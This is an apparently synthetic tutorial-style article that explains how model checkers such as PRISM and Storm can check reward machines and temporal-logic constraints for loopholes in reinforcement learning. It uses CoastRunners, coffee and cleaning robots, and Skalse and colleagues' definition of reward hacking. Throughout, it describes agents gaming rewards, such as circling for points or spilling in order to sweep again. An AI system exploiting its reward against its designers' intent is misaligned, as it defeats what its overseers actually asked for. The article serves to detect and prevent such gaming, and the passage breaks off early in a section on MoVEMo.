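# Model checking reward machines and temporal-logic task specifications for loopholes

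## Reward machines, temporal logic and model checking

Model checking is a set of methods for computing whether every possible behaviour of a system satisfies a property written in a formal language. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The two can be combined when the reward is specified formally, either as a small automaton called a reward machine or as a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time. If the environment also has a finite model, a program can work out what every possible agent could achieve in it and report any way of earning the reward that the designer would have ruled out.

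Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a well-known example of such an outcome in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress round the course. They had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributed the failure to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it learns a task more easily. The reward for hitting targets had changed which behaviour was optimal,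 so on this account the agent learned correctly and a better learner would also have circled.

Clark and Amodei discovered the problem by training an agent and watching it. To prove in advance that no agent would behave this way, they would have needed a model of the environment, a reward in a form that a program can analyse, and a constraint. A constraint is a condition that the designer wants met and writes down separately from the reward, such as "the boat eventually crosses the finishing line". A loophole is then a way of acting that reaches a stated level of reward while breaking the constraint with positive probability.

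### Environments, policies and reward machines

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions and, for each state s and action a, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to each next state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies depend only on the current state. Papers on formal methods call a policy a "strategy" or "scheduler" and usually define it more broadly. For example, *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) defines a strategy as a function from the whole history so far to a probability distribution over actions, so a policy may use memory and randomness. A claim that no policy does something has to cover these policies too. Once a policy is fixed, the only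 uncertainty left in the MDP is chance, and the result is a Markov chain.

A policy earns a reward rₜ at each step t, and its discounted return is the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Earning 1 point at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 points if γ is 0.99. If a designer gives 50 points for crossing the finishing line, which ends the race, and 1 point for each step of circling, then circling forever gives a return of 100 at that discount factor. A policy that circles and then finishes gets a lower return, however long it circles first.

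A label is a yes-or-no fact about a state of the environment that the designer cares about, such as "at the coffee machine" (c) or "at the office" (o). A labelling function L gives the set of facts that hold in each state. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, suggest thinking of labels as knowledge that the user provides. A machine or formula defined over labels cannot distinguish two states that have the same labels.

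Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* to speed up learning. They pointed out that somebody always has to program the reward function, yet the learning algorithm normally receives only its numerical outputs. An algorithm with access to the function's structure can split the task into stages and learn them separately. The same access lets a model checker analyse the reward function.

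A reward machine has a finite set U of states, a starting state u₀, a function that gives the next machine state from the current state and labels, and a function that gives the reward for each transition. The paper's introduction sketches a two-state machine for delivering coffee. In u₀ the robot has no coffee. The label c (coffee) moves the machine to u₁ with a reward of 0. In u₁ the robot has coffee, and the label o (office) gives a reward of 1. The sketch does not specify what happens next. We assume here that the machine then returns to u₀, so the robot must fetch a new cup before it can be rewarded again, and that every other label leaves the state unchanged and gives a reward of 0. The sequence "nothing, coffee, nothing, office" then gives rewards of 0, 0, 0, 1. The sequence "office, nothing, coffee" gives only zeros, because the robot reaches the office before it has coffee.

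An ordinary reward function of the current state and action could not do this, because the same step into the office is worth 1 on some occasions and 0 on others. The machine's state records the history needed to distinguish them. Corazza and colleagues note that computer scientists call the device a Mealy machine, and that Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove had proposed finite-state machines for history-dependent rewards in 1996.

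A fuller example from Toro Icarte and colleagues shows that a reward machine can also encode prohibitions. The office floor has decorations that break if the robot steps on them, and the machine has four states: no coffee, coffee, delivered, and broken. After a breakage, the machine stays in "broken" permanently and gives no further reward, so the robot gets the reward of 1 only if it delivers the coffee without breaking a decoration.

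A reward machine's finite memory limits the rewards it can express. A machine with a single state can express any reward that depends only on the current transition. Larger machines can express rewards that depend on the history, provided that a finite set of regular expressions (patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition) can tell the relevant histories apart. For example, a machine can give a reward for the third cup, but it cannot make the reward for each cup proportional to the number of cups so far, because that takes an unbounded counter. The longer treatment, *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), adds that these machines can express the kinds of properties over time that people usually write in linear temporal logic.

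### Four formulas and two kinds of automaton

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for describing runs, which are infinite sequences of states. An LTL formula is either true or false of a whole run. The two most used operators are G ("always") and F ("eventually"). Nesting them gives two other common patterns, GF ("infinitely often") and FG ("eventually always").

| Formula | Reading | Example |
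|---|---|---|
| G ¬spill | always | the robot never spills the coffee |
| F finish | eventually | the boat crosses the line at some point |
| G F office | infinitely often | the robot keeps coming back to the office, with gaps of any length |
| F G docked | eventually for ever | from some moment on, the robot stays in its dock |

The last two are easy to confuse. The manual of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, gives an example of each. G F "send" means that the system sends a message infinitely often, and F G ("error" and not "repair") means that an error occurs and is never repaired. If the boat in the lagoon circles forever, it satisfies "infinitely often at a target" but violates "eventually finish".

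The formulas also differ in whether a finite stretch of behaviour can prove or disprove them. One spill disproves G ¬spill, and one crossing of the line proves F finish. No finite stretch can prove or disprove G F office, because a robot that has visited the office a thousand times may never return, and one that has stayed away for a year may still come back. Ordinary finite automata accept or reject when the input ends, so such formulas need automata that accept or reject infinite runs.

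Standard algorithms translate any LTL formula into an automaton of this sort. It reads labels and changes state like a reward machine, but it has an acceptance condition instead of rewards. The simpler kind of condition is the Büchi condition. The designer or the algorithm marks some transitions as accepting, and the automaton accepts a run if at least one accepting transition occurs infinitely often. For G F office, a single state with two loops is enough. The loop for labels that include "office" is accepting, and the other is not. For G ¬spill, the automaton repeats an accepting loop until the first spill, which sends it to a trap with no accepting transitions. For F finish, it stays in a state without accepting transitions until the boat crosses the line, then reaches an accepting loop.

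F G docked is harder, because no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises it. An automaton is deterministic if its current state and the labels it reads always determine its next state. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can recognise F G docked by guessing when the robot will dock for good. Guessing is a problem in a random environment, because in general the right guess may depend on random events that have not happened yet. Tools often avoid guessing by using a deterministic automaton with a Rabin condition, which consists of one or more pairs of sets of transitions. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, every transition in the first set occurs only finitely often and some transition in the second set occurs infinitely often. One state and one pair are enough for F G docked, with the transitions that read "not docked" in the first set and those that read "docked" in the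 second.

### Building a product

What an agent should do depends on both the state of the MDP and the state of the reward machine. In an MDP for the coffee robot, the hall is one state, whether or not the robot is holding a cup. The reward machine records whether the robot is holding a cup, but not where the robot is. Each state of their product is a pair of an environment state and a machine state.

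As an example, suppose the robot is in a corridor of three cells, with the kitchen (label c) at one end, the hall (no label) in the middle and the office (label o) at the other end. The robot can try to move towards the kitchen or the office. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is, and pushing against an end wall does nothing. Three cells and two machine states make six pairs. To build the product, we start from the pair (hall, u₀), try each action, look up the labels of the cell where the robot lands, and let the machine take the matching transition. We then repeat this for every new pair.

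| Present pair | Attempted move | Pair after a successful move | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| hall, u₀ | to kitchen | kitchen, u₁ | 0 |
| hall, u₀ | to office | office, u₀ | 0 |
| kitchen, u₁ | to office | hall, u₁ | 0 |
| hall, u₁ | to kitchen | kitchen, u₁ | 0 |
| hall, u₁ | to office | office, u₀ | 1 |
| office, u₀ | to kitchen | hall, u₀ | 0 |

After a failed move, the pair stays the same and the reward is 0. Only four of the six pairs occur. The robot cannot be in the kitchen without coffee, because arriving there moves the machine to u₁, or in the office with coffee, because it hands the cup over on arrival.

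The hall appears twice, and the right action differs: towards the kitchen without coffee, towards the office with it. A policy that sees only the cell and always turns the same way in the hall never delivers anything. In the product, by contrast, the reward for a transition depends only on the pair before and the pair after. As Toro Icarte and colleagues observe, the product is therefore an ordinary MDP, and any policy for it earns the same expected reward in the original environment with the machine attached. (Their product uses the labels of the state the agent enters. Hahn and colleagues use the labels of the state it leaves, which shifts the reward by a step.)

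With γ at 0.99, the best possible discounted return from the starting pair is about 22.4, which the robot achieves by going back and forth between the kitchen and the office. If one transition has the wrong target, so that the machine stays in u₁ after giving the reward, a robot that has fetched one cup can go to the office, push against the end wall and collect 1 at every step, because each step ends in a cell labelled o. The best return rises to about 97.7, and the best policy never makes a second trip to the kitchen. This is the same kind of error as the one in CoastRunners.

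A designer can combine an automaton for an LTL formula with the MDP in the same way. Each product state then pairs an MDP state with an automaton state, which tracks the status of the formula, and a product transition is accepting if its automaton transition is accepting. A designer can also attach both a reward machine and an automaton for a constraint, giving each product state three components. Each addition multiplies the number of states, which becomes a serious obstacle in larger models.

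### What PRISM and Storm compute

PRISM and Storm are probabilistic model checkers. Given a finite model and a property, they compute the largest or smallest probability or expected reward that any policy can achieve. In PRISM's notation, Pmax=? [ F "goal" ] returns the highest probability, over all policies, of reaching a state labelled "goal". Pmin returns the lowest probability, and Rmax and Rmin return the highest and lowest expected reward. A query with a bound, such as P<0.01 [ F "error" ], is true of an MDP only if the probability of reaching an "error" state is below 0.01 under every policy. PRISM can add up reward until the run reaches a target, up to a time limit, or forever. A standard way to include a discount factor γ is to end the run with probability 1 − γ after each step, which makes the expected total reward equal to the expected discounted return.

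The program solves an equation for each state, because there are infinitely many policies with memory and it cannot check them one by one. When the aim is to find the highest probability of reaching a goal, x(s) is 1 at goal states and 0 at states that cannot reach the goal. At every other state, x(s) is the maximum, over the actions available in s, of the expected value of x at the next state. The solution gives the best result that any policy can achieve from each state, including policies that use memory or randomness. This holds because, for reaching a goal or for discounted return, some policy that depends only on the current product state does as well as the best of them.

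Büchi conditions take more work, since no single state counts as the goal. Hahn and colleagues describe the standard procedure. The checker deletes every product state from which no accepting transition is reachable. It then deletes every action that might lead to a deleted state, along with any state that has no actions left, and repeats these steps on the smaller model. Suppose the corridor had an open stairwell from which the robot could not climb out, and the condition was to visit the office infinitely often. The checker would first delete the stairwell, then every action that risks a fall into it. The process stops after at most as many rounds as there are states. From each surviving state, some policy meets the condition with probability 1. For the other states, a linear program gives the highest probability of meeting it that any policy can achieve.

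In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) demonstrate such queries on Orchard, a children's game in which the players try to pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. The players roll a die and can choose which fruit to pick only when it shows a basket. The full game has about 22,500 states. Storm calculates that the highest probability of winning is 0.6314 and that the average game lasts between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds, depending on how the players choose. Although the search covers every state, these values are numerical approximations whose accuracy depends on a tolerance, by default one in a million. When Volk and colleagues loosened the tolerance to 0.1, Storm returned 0.5815 for the same winning probability.

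The programs can also return a path or a policy as evidence for an answer. When a property of the form "on every path, always safe" fails, PRISM generates a counterexample, which is a path that leads to an unsafe state. For a query about a maximum, PRISM can export a policy that attains the maximum, as a list of actions by state. If the policy needs memory, as policies for LTL queries in general do, the list refers to states of the product.

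Sampling is a different procedure that generates many random runs and counts how many have the property. PRISM offers this too, for models too large to build in full. By a formula in its manual, estimating a probability to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence takes about 18,400 runs. That is feasible, but the estimate applies to only one way of choosing actions. When sampling runs of an MDP, PRISM chooses uniformly at random among the available actions and displays a warning. The manual describes the technique as ill-suited to MDPs. A boat steered at random is unlikely to circle in time with the reappearance of three targets, so a sample in which that never happens is weak evidence about what a trained agent will do.

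### The reward machine, one policy, or all policies

People who say they have model-checked a reinforcement-learning task may have checked any of three objects, and the result means something different for each.

A checker can examine the reward machine alone, without an environment, to see whether any sequence of labels produces a reward that the designer did not intend. In the faulty coffee machine, "coffee, office, office" earns two rewards for one cup, and a checker can find that sequence without a floor plan or any probabilities. The check covers all label sequences, including those that no actual building would allow.

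Checking one trained policy requires the environment and a particular agent, such as a trained neural network. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that applying the policy to the MDP resolves every choice and leaves a Markov chain. A program such as Storm can then compute the exact probability that the property holds, but this result applies only to that policy. For example, Volk and colleagues took the Orchard policy that maximises the chance of winning and found that it collects all the cherries before the raven arrives with probability 0.7726. The maximum over all policies is 0.9121, so if this were a behaviour to avoid, the first figure would understate how likely another policy could make it.

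The question about the boat concerns all policies of the product, because a designer cannot tell beforehand which one training will find. Answering it requires considering the environment, the reward machine and the constraint together, with a query that mentions both the reward and the constraint. For the corridor with the faulty machine, suppose the constraint is that the robot is never rewarded twice for the same cup. One policy for this product breaks the constraint and earns the full 97.7. Under this policy, the robot fetches one cup, walks to the office, and pushes against the wall forever.

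## A cleaning robot: how to ask whether any policy can exploit the reward

In the corridor with the faulty coffee machine, the policy that broke the constraint also earned the highest return, so searching for the best return was enough to expose it. Other rewards give good and bad behaviour the same return, or give bad behaviour only slightly less. The result then depends on exactly what the designer asks the model checker. We made up a smaller example to show how the results differ.

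A robot looks after one room, which can be dirty or clean. The room starts dirty. In a dirty room the robot has only one action, "sweep", which makes the room clean. In a clean room it can "wait", which changes nothing, or "spill", which makes the room dirty again. All actions are deterministic. The constraint is G ¬spill, "the robot never spills", and the discount factor is 0.9. We number the steps from 0, so a reward at step t is multiplied by 0.9ᵗ. The robot always sweeps at step 0 and can first spill at step 1.

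### Four reward machines for the same room

Machine A gives a reward of 1 for every sweep. If the robot never spills anything, it sweeps once and earns 1. If it spills whenever the room is clean, it sweeps at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. No policy can sweep more often than that, so the best policy is to keep spilling and sweeping forever.

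The obvious repair is to penalize spills. Machine B gives a reward of 1 for every sweep and deducts c for every spill. From a clean room, one round of spilling and sweeping loses c now and earns 1 a step later, which is worth 0.9. The robot therefore loses by repeating the loop only when c exceeds 0.9. With c at 0.5, the best policy still spills for ever and earns about 2.89. The break-even penalty depends on the environment as well as on the reward. If a sweep succeeded only half the time, the robot would wait longer for its next reward, and the break-even penalty would fall to about 0.82. A designer can calculate this by hand for one room, but a larger environment requires a model and a solver.

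Machine C also removes the incentive, but by giving a reward of 1 for the first sweep and nothing afterwards. It needs two states, "not yet rewarded" and "rewarded". Since the robot cannot avoid the first sweep, every policy earns exactly 1, whether it spills or not. Machine D gives the same reward as machine C but deducts 1 for every spill. A policy that never spills earns 1, and one that spills with any positive probability earns less.

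The return from each of the four machines depends only on N, the expected discounted number of spills. N is the sum over all steps t of 0.9ᵗ times the probability that the robot spills at step t. It is 0 for a robot that never spills and about 4.74 for one that spills at every opportunity. The robot sweeps one step after every spill, which gives the returns below.

| Machine | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|
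| A | 1 for every sweep | 1 + 0.9N |
| B | 1 for every sweep, −c for every spill | 1 + (0.9 − c)N |
| C | 1 for the first sweep only | 1 |
| D | 1 for the first sweep, −1 for every spill | 1 − N |

### Four queries

The simplest query is for the maximum return that any policy can achieve. It leaves out the constraint, so it only helps a designer who already knows what return a good policy should get. A designer who expects a return of about 1 from the cleaning robot would suspect a loophole on seeing a maximum of 5.26.

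A designer can then ask for the best return with zero probability of a violation. For a constraint of the form "never", the solver first prunes the product, much as it did around the open stairwell, and then maximises the reward in what is left. In the robot's room, pruning just means deleting "spill". The difference between the two returns measures how much reward a policy can gain by breaking the constraint. For machine A it is 4.26. (A designer who finds such a gap may prefer to put the constraint strictly before the reward, a remedy that comes up with the patrolling robot below.)

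If the two returns are equal, some optimal policy is safe, but others may not be. The designer therefore also needs the largest violation probability among all optimal policies. To compute it, the solver finds the best return from each product state, deletes every action that doesn't attain it, and then finds the highest probability of a spill in the model that remains. This covers all optimal policies because, with discounting, a policy is optimal exactly when it never takes a deleted action. Under machine A, spilling in a clean room yields a return of 4.74 and waiting one step first yields 4.26, so the solver deletes "wait". Under machine D, once the robot has received the reward, waiting yields 0 and spilling yields −1, so the solver deletes "spill". Under machine C, both actions yield 0, so the solver keeps both.

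| Machine | Best return | Best return without a spill | Largest probability of a spill under an optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.26 | 1 | 1 |
| B, c = 0.5 | 2.89 | 1 | 1 |
| B, c = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Machines C and D have the same best return and the same best safe return, so only the last column distinguishes them. Machine C's reward does not steer training away from spilling, so whether the trained robot spills depends on chance factors such as its initial behaviour. Asking the solver for an example of an optimal policy does not show whether the robot will spill either, because the solver chooses arbitrarily among the tied policies.

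The remaining query computes the whole trade-off between reward and violation probability, and a designer can pose it in two ways. To find how much return is lost by limiting violations, the designer caps the violation probability and asks for the best return under that cap. For machine A with a cap of v, the best return is 1 + 4.26v, because runs without a spill earn 1 and runs with one earn at most 5.26. To look for loopholes, the designer instead sets a minimum return and asks for the largest violation probability among policies that achieve it. For machine A, that probability is 1 for every minimum return up to 5.26.

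The choice between minimizing and maximizing violation matters most for machine D. If we maximize return and minimize violation, the curve is a single point with a return of 1 and no spills, so the reward looks flawless. The loophole search instead looks for the largest violation probability at each return level, which is 0 at a return of exactly 1 but 1 at every level below that.

In PRISM, such queries take the form multi(…), which is by default true if some policy meets all the listed conditions at once, whereas an ordinary query with a bound is true only if it holds for all policies. To look for a loophole, a designer could write multi(R{"pay"}>=5 [ C ], P>=0.5 [ F "spill" ]), where "pay" names the reward and C stands for its cumulative total. The designer hopes for the result "false", which means that no policy meets both conditions.

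### Nearly optimal policies can still spill

Under machine D, every optimal policy is safe. But training rarely produces an exactly optimal policy, so we should also check whether near-optimal policies are safe.

Suppose a robot sweeps, waits, and spills once at step 44. The penalty of 1 is discounted to 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.0097, so the robot earns about 0.99. This is less than 1 percent below the best return, yet the robot breaks the constraint with certainty. A robot that behaves well until step 60 and then spills at every opportunity forever also earns more than 0.99.

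The policy does not have to count steps. Suppose the robot spills with probability 0.0011 whenever the room is clean, or about once in 900 clean steps. It also earns slightly more than 0.99, and it will eventually spill with probability 1. This is closer to what a trained agent might do, because many learning methods produce policies that give every action at least a small probability.

A larger penalty only delays the problem. If machine D deducted 100 per spill instead of 1, a single spill would reduce the return by less than 0.01 from step 88 onwards instead of from step 44. The same argument applies to any bounded, discounted reward. An agent's actions after step T can change its return by at most a constant times γᵀ, which approaches zero as T grows. For a large enough T, an agent can therefore follow an optimal policy for T steps, then do the worst thing still available, and remain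 within any given distance of the optimum. So a nearly optimal return can rule out late violations only if the environment makes them impossible by then.

The tolerance of a numerical solver raises the same difficulty. A solver that accepts any policy whose return is within one part in a million of the best will accept one that spills at step 132. So under machine D, the largest violation probability is 0 for exactly optimal policies and 1 for policies that are optimal only within the tolerance. Deleting the suboptimal actions avoids the problem, provided the solver can reliably distinguish ties from small differences.

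### Two objectives in one linear program

Questions about merely good policies concern two quantities under the same policy. The solver cannot maximise each quantity separately, because the two maxima may come from different policies. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an algorithm for this kind of problem. Given an MDP, formulas φ₁, …, φₖ and a probability rᵢ for each φᵢ, the algorithm decides whether some policy satisfies every φᵢ with probability at least rᵢ, and constructs one if it exists.

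We can try it on the robot, with the formulas GF swept ("the robot sweeps infinitely often") and G ¬spill. No run satisfies both, because the robot has to spill something before it can sweep a clean room again. Suppose we want a policy that satisfies each formula with probability at least 0.5. The robot can toss a coin after the first sweep, then wait forever on heads or spill at every opportunity on tails. It needs the coin because a deterministic policy always produces the same run in this environment. It also needs to remember the result, because if it tossed a new coin at every clean step, it would eventually spill with probability 1. Etessami and colleagues use a similar example to show that policies for several objectives may need both randomness and memory.

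The algorithm turns questions about infinite runs into questions about reaching a goal. It forms the product of the MDP with an automaton for each formula. For each set of formulas, it finds the product states from which some policy satisfies the whole set with probability 1. From those states it adds an action that leads to a new goal state, where the run stays. Taking that action represents committing to a policy that satisfies the set. In the clean room, the robot can commit either to spilling and sweeping forever or to waiting forever.

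What remains is a linear program, which means a problem of finding numbers that satisfy linear equations and inequalities. For each state s that is not a goal and each action a, the variable y(s, a) stands for the expected number of times the policy takes a in s. These numbers have to balance. The expected number of departures from a state equals the probability of starting there plus the expected number of arrivals:

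Σₐ y(s, a) = α(s) + Σₛ′,ₐ′ p(s | s′, a′) · y(s′, a′)

Here α(s) is the probability that the run starts in s. A run enters a goal at most once, so the expected number of arrivals at a goal is the probability of reaching it. To meet the requirement on φᵢ, the probabilities of reaching the goals whose sets contain φᵢ must add up to at least rᵢ, which is another linear inequality.

The room starts dirty and the robot sweeps once, so one unit of probability arrives in the clean room and must be divided between the two commitments. Giving 0.5 to each meets the requirement. If the requirement were 0.6 for each, the program would have no solution, which would prove that no policy exists. When there is a solution, the policy takes action a in state s with probability y(s, a) divided by the sum of y(s, a′) over all actions a′. The policy needs no memory beyond the current state in the product with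 the added goals, but in the original room the robot has to remember its commitment.

Without discounting, expected visit counts can be infinite, for example if the robot waits forever without committing. Etessami and colleagues deal with this by first removing the states from which no goal is reachable. They also allow requirements with a strict inequality, such as "violates the constraint with probability greater than 0", which is how a loophole was defined above. For these, they add a variable z to the program and require the probability to be at least the bound plus z. The solver then maximizes z, and the required policy exists if the largest z is above 0.

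The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP and, in the worst case, doubly exponential in the length of the LTL formulas, the same upper bound as for a single formula. The MDP is usually far larger than the formulas, so its size tends to matter more. Calculating the complete trade-off curve is harder than testing one point on it. Etessami and colleagues constructed MDPs with n states in which the curve for just two goals has at least n^(c log n) corners for some constant c > 0, which grows faster than any polynomial. They also showed that, for any ε > 0, a program can approximate the curve in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and in 1/ε. The program finds a set of achievable points such that every achievable combination exceeds one of them by at most a factor of 1 + ε.

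### Drawing the trade-off curve

Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, developed a method for larger models and for expected rewards as well as probabilities. A Pareto curve consists of the achievable combinations of these values that no policy can improve in one respect without losing in another. Their method finds points on the curve by solving a series of ordinary single-objective problems.

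In each round, the solver assigns a weight to each objective and adds the weighted objectives into one total. It finds a policy that maximises this total by value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate for every state until the estimates barely change. That policy's values for the separate objectives give a point on the curve. No policy can have a larger weighted total, so the maximum also limits where the curve can lie. The points found so far bound the curve from below, and the limits bound it from above. The solver chooses the next weights to target the largest remaining gap between these bounds and stops when the gap falls below a chosen tolerance.

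This works because the achievable combinations form a convex set. A policy can achieve any point on the line between two achievable points by choosing randomly between two deterministic policies at the start and following the chosen one from then on. The robot that tosses a coin once does this.

To apply the method to machine D we need some preparation, since it maximises total rewards without discounting. We replace the discount factor by random stopping, as in the previous section, and end the run with probability 0.1 after each step. The method also requires non-negative rewards when there is no time limit, because mixing gains and losses in an unlimited total can make the calculation unsound. Machine D's penalties break that rule. We can add 1 to the reward for every step, which raises the return of every policy by exactly 10, since a run lasts ten steps on average whatever the robot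 does. We then subtract the 10 again when reading the results. (The totals must also be finite, so machine A without its discount factor would not qualify.)

To search for loopholes, we maximise two objectives, return and the probability of a spill, and plot each policy as the point (return, probability). With all the weight on return, the best policy waits forever, which gives (1, 0). With all the weight on spilling, the robot spills at step 1, which it is still running to do with probability 0.9. If it then waits, its return is 0.1, which gives (0.1, 0.9). With equal weights, no policy does better than these two, because the expected number of spills is at least the probability of a spill, so return and probability add up to at most 1. The curve is therefore the straight line between the two points, and the search finds it in three rounds.

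The method also needed few rounds on larger models. Forejt and colleagues added it to PRISM and compared it with an earlier implementation based on linear programming. For a model of a consensus protocol with 61,017 states, one query took 144 seconds by linear programming and 0.87 seconds by the new method. The older implementation ran out of memory on their largest model, a task scheduler with 2,457,510 states. The new method drew that model's trade-off between completion time and energy from ten points in about an hour and a half. With three objectives, a model of team formation needed about 60 points. The number of rounds is exponential in the worst case, but none of their benchmarks came near that.

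### Random stopping hides late violations

The curve for machine D is correct for the model we gave the method, but that model doesn't exactly match the robot's room. At a return of 0.99, the curve shows a maximum spill probability of 0.01, yet we already know a policy that earns 0.99 and always spills, at step 44. In the stopped model, the run usually ends before step 44, so the checker counts a spill only in the 0.97 percent of runs that last long enough.

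Random stopping therefore preserves the return but changes the constraint from "never spill" to "never spill before the stop". That is the right constraint if somebody will switch the robot off at random, with probability 0.1 after each step. But designers usually choose the discount factor to make learning easier or keep the sums finite, not to represent a chance of shutdown. Treating spills as a second discounted reward leads to the same problem, since a spill at step 44 counts for less than 0.01.

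The stopped model still lets us limit the probability of an early spill. A spill in the first ten steps, numbered 0 to 9, happens before the stop with probability at least 0.9⁹, or about 0.387. If the checker finds a spill probability of at most 0.01 in the stopped model, the true probability of a spill in those ten steps is at most 0.01/0.387, or about 2.6 percent. The bound weakens as the period grows, and by step 44 it exceeds 100 percent.

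Another way to repair the model is to let the random event end the rewards instead of the run. Each product state then also records whether rewards have ended, and the automaton for the constraint keeps reading labels after they do. This model misses no violation, but it can give false alarms because the checker considers policies that depend on whether rewards have ended. Under machine D, such a policy can wait until then and spill without reducing its return, so the checker reports a return of exactly 1 together with a spill probability of 1. No real robot could follow this policy, because the event exists only in the model.

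### What a guarantee has to name

The searches so far looked for a policy that breaks a constraint while earning a return above a certain level. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) showed that designers can almost never find a reward that meets a stronger condition, that no increase in the measured reward ever makes the true outcome worse.

They compare two reward functions in the same environment, such as the reward an agent trains on (the proxy) and the reward the designer really cares about (the true reward). Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the returns of a policy π under the two functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

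J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then improves the first return and worsens the second. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. Suppose machine D is the true reward for the cleaning robot and machine A is the proxy. Changing from never spilling to always spilling raises the return under A from 1 to 5.26 and lowers it under D from 1 to −3.74, so the pair is hackable.

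A pair of reward functions can be unhackable for two uninteresting reasons. The first is that one of the functions gives every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues call such functions trivial. Machine C is trivial, so no policy improves on another under it and it is unhackable with respect to any other reward, yet it permits unlimited spilling. The second is that the two functions are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order. Machine B with a penalty of 1 gives a return of 1 − 0.1N and machine D gives 1 − N, so both rank policies by how little they spill.

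The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues is that, for the set of all policies in any finite MDP, if two reward functions are unhackable and neither is trivial, then they are equivalent. The proof is short if policies may use memory. An unhackable pair has a policy that is best under both functions and one that is worst under both. Consider a mixture that plays the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture's return rises steadily under both functions. Any other policy π has the same return as the mixture under the first function at some λ = α, and under the second at some λ = β. If α and β differed, a mixture with λ halfway between them would be better than π under one function and worse under the other, so the pair would be hackable. So α equals β for every policy, and both functions order policies in the same way. The proof for policies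 without memory is longer and uses the fact that return is a linear function of how often, with discounting, the policy takes each action in each state.

Whether a pair of rewards is hackable can depend on whether the policy may act at random, as another example from the paper shows. A different cleaning robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. The proxy pays 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot always makes a definite choice of rooms, this pair is unhackable, even though the proxy leaves out a room. But suppose the robot can also toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic or nothing. This policy earns 0.5 on average under both rewards, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The pair is now hackable, because switching from the kitchen to the coin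 toss raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

The theorem still holds if we ignore the bad policies that a competent learner would avoid. Skalse and colleagues proved it for the set of policies whose return is within any fixed positive distance of the best, and for the set of nearly deterministic policies. It does not hold for finite sets of policies. In any finite set where at least two policies behave differently, such as the set of deterministic policies without memory, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it.

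"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" acknowledges that its definition is strict. A pair of reward functions counts as hackable even if the two policies differ only slightly, or if no training process would ever move from one to the other. The definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, which are mostly harmless. The paper's example is that an agent is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. A proof that a pair is hackable is therefore weak evidence that an agent will exploit the reward. The theorem does show that a designer can have "more reward is never worse" over all policies only if the proxy is trivial or already orders policies exactly as the true reward does (leaving aside the case where the true reward is itself trivial).

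Machine D shows the same difficulty when the second quantity is the probability of breaking the constraint. A robot that spills at step 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never spills earns 0.55. The robot that certainly spills at step 44 earns 0.99, so it has a higher return and is twice as likely to violate the constraint. (That probability is not a discounted reward, so the theorem itself does not cover this case.)

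A statement about a threshold can hold even where the ordering fails, because it does not compare policies. For machine D, every policy that earns exactly 1 is safe forever, and every policy that earns at least 0.99 has at most a 2.6 percent probability of spilling within the first ten steps. A designer can check both statements if someone has written down the requirement "never spill", but in some later cases the requirement was missing.

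The alternative is to restrict the set of policies. In the original two-state room, the cleaning robot has only two deterministic policies without memory. It can always wait when the room is clean, or always spill. Under machine D, waiting earns 1 and spilling earns −3.74, so within that set a return of 0.99 proves that the robot never spills. To rely on this, the designer must also show that training can only produce policies from the set. A neural network that receives the step number as input could learn to spill at step 44, and one that chooses its actions at random could spill at any time.

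## A simulated racing car: checking the reward machine alone

The checks on the cleaning robot needed a complete model of its room, which had only two states. A car on a race track is much harder to model, because its position and speed vary continuously and other cars block its way. One option is to check only the reward, without modelling the environment. Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues (2018), in *MoVEMo*, made an early attempt to do this with a model checker. They wanted to catch rewards that encourage reward hacking, and their examples include the boat in CoastRunners and a cleaning robot that makes its own mess.

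### From goals to a trained driver

The method has four steps: modelling, verifying, enforcing and monitoring. In the modelling step, the designer draws each goal as an automaton in UPPAAL, a model checker for state machines with clocks and numerical variables. A transition can have a guard, which is a condition such as x > 20, and an update, which assigns a value to a variable such as the reward. Unlike the reward machines described so far, these automata read numbers as well as events, and several run in parallel. Each gives its own reward, and the method combines these into one number.

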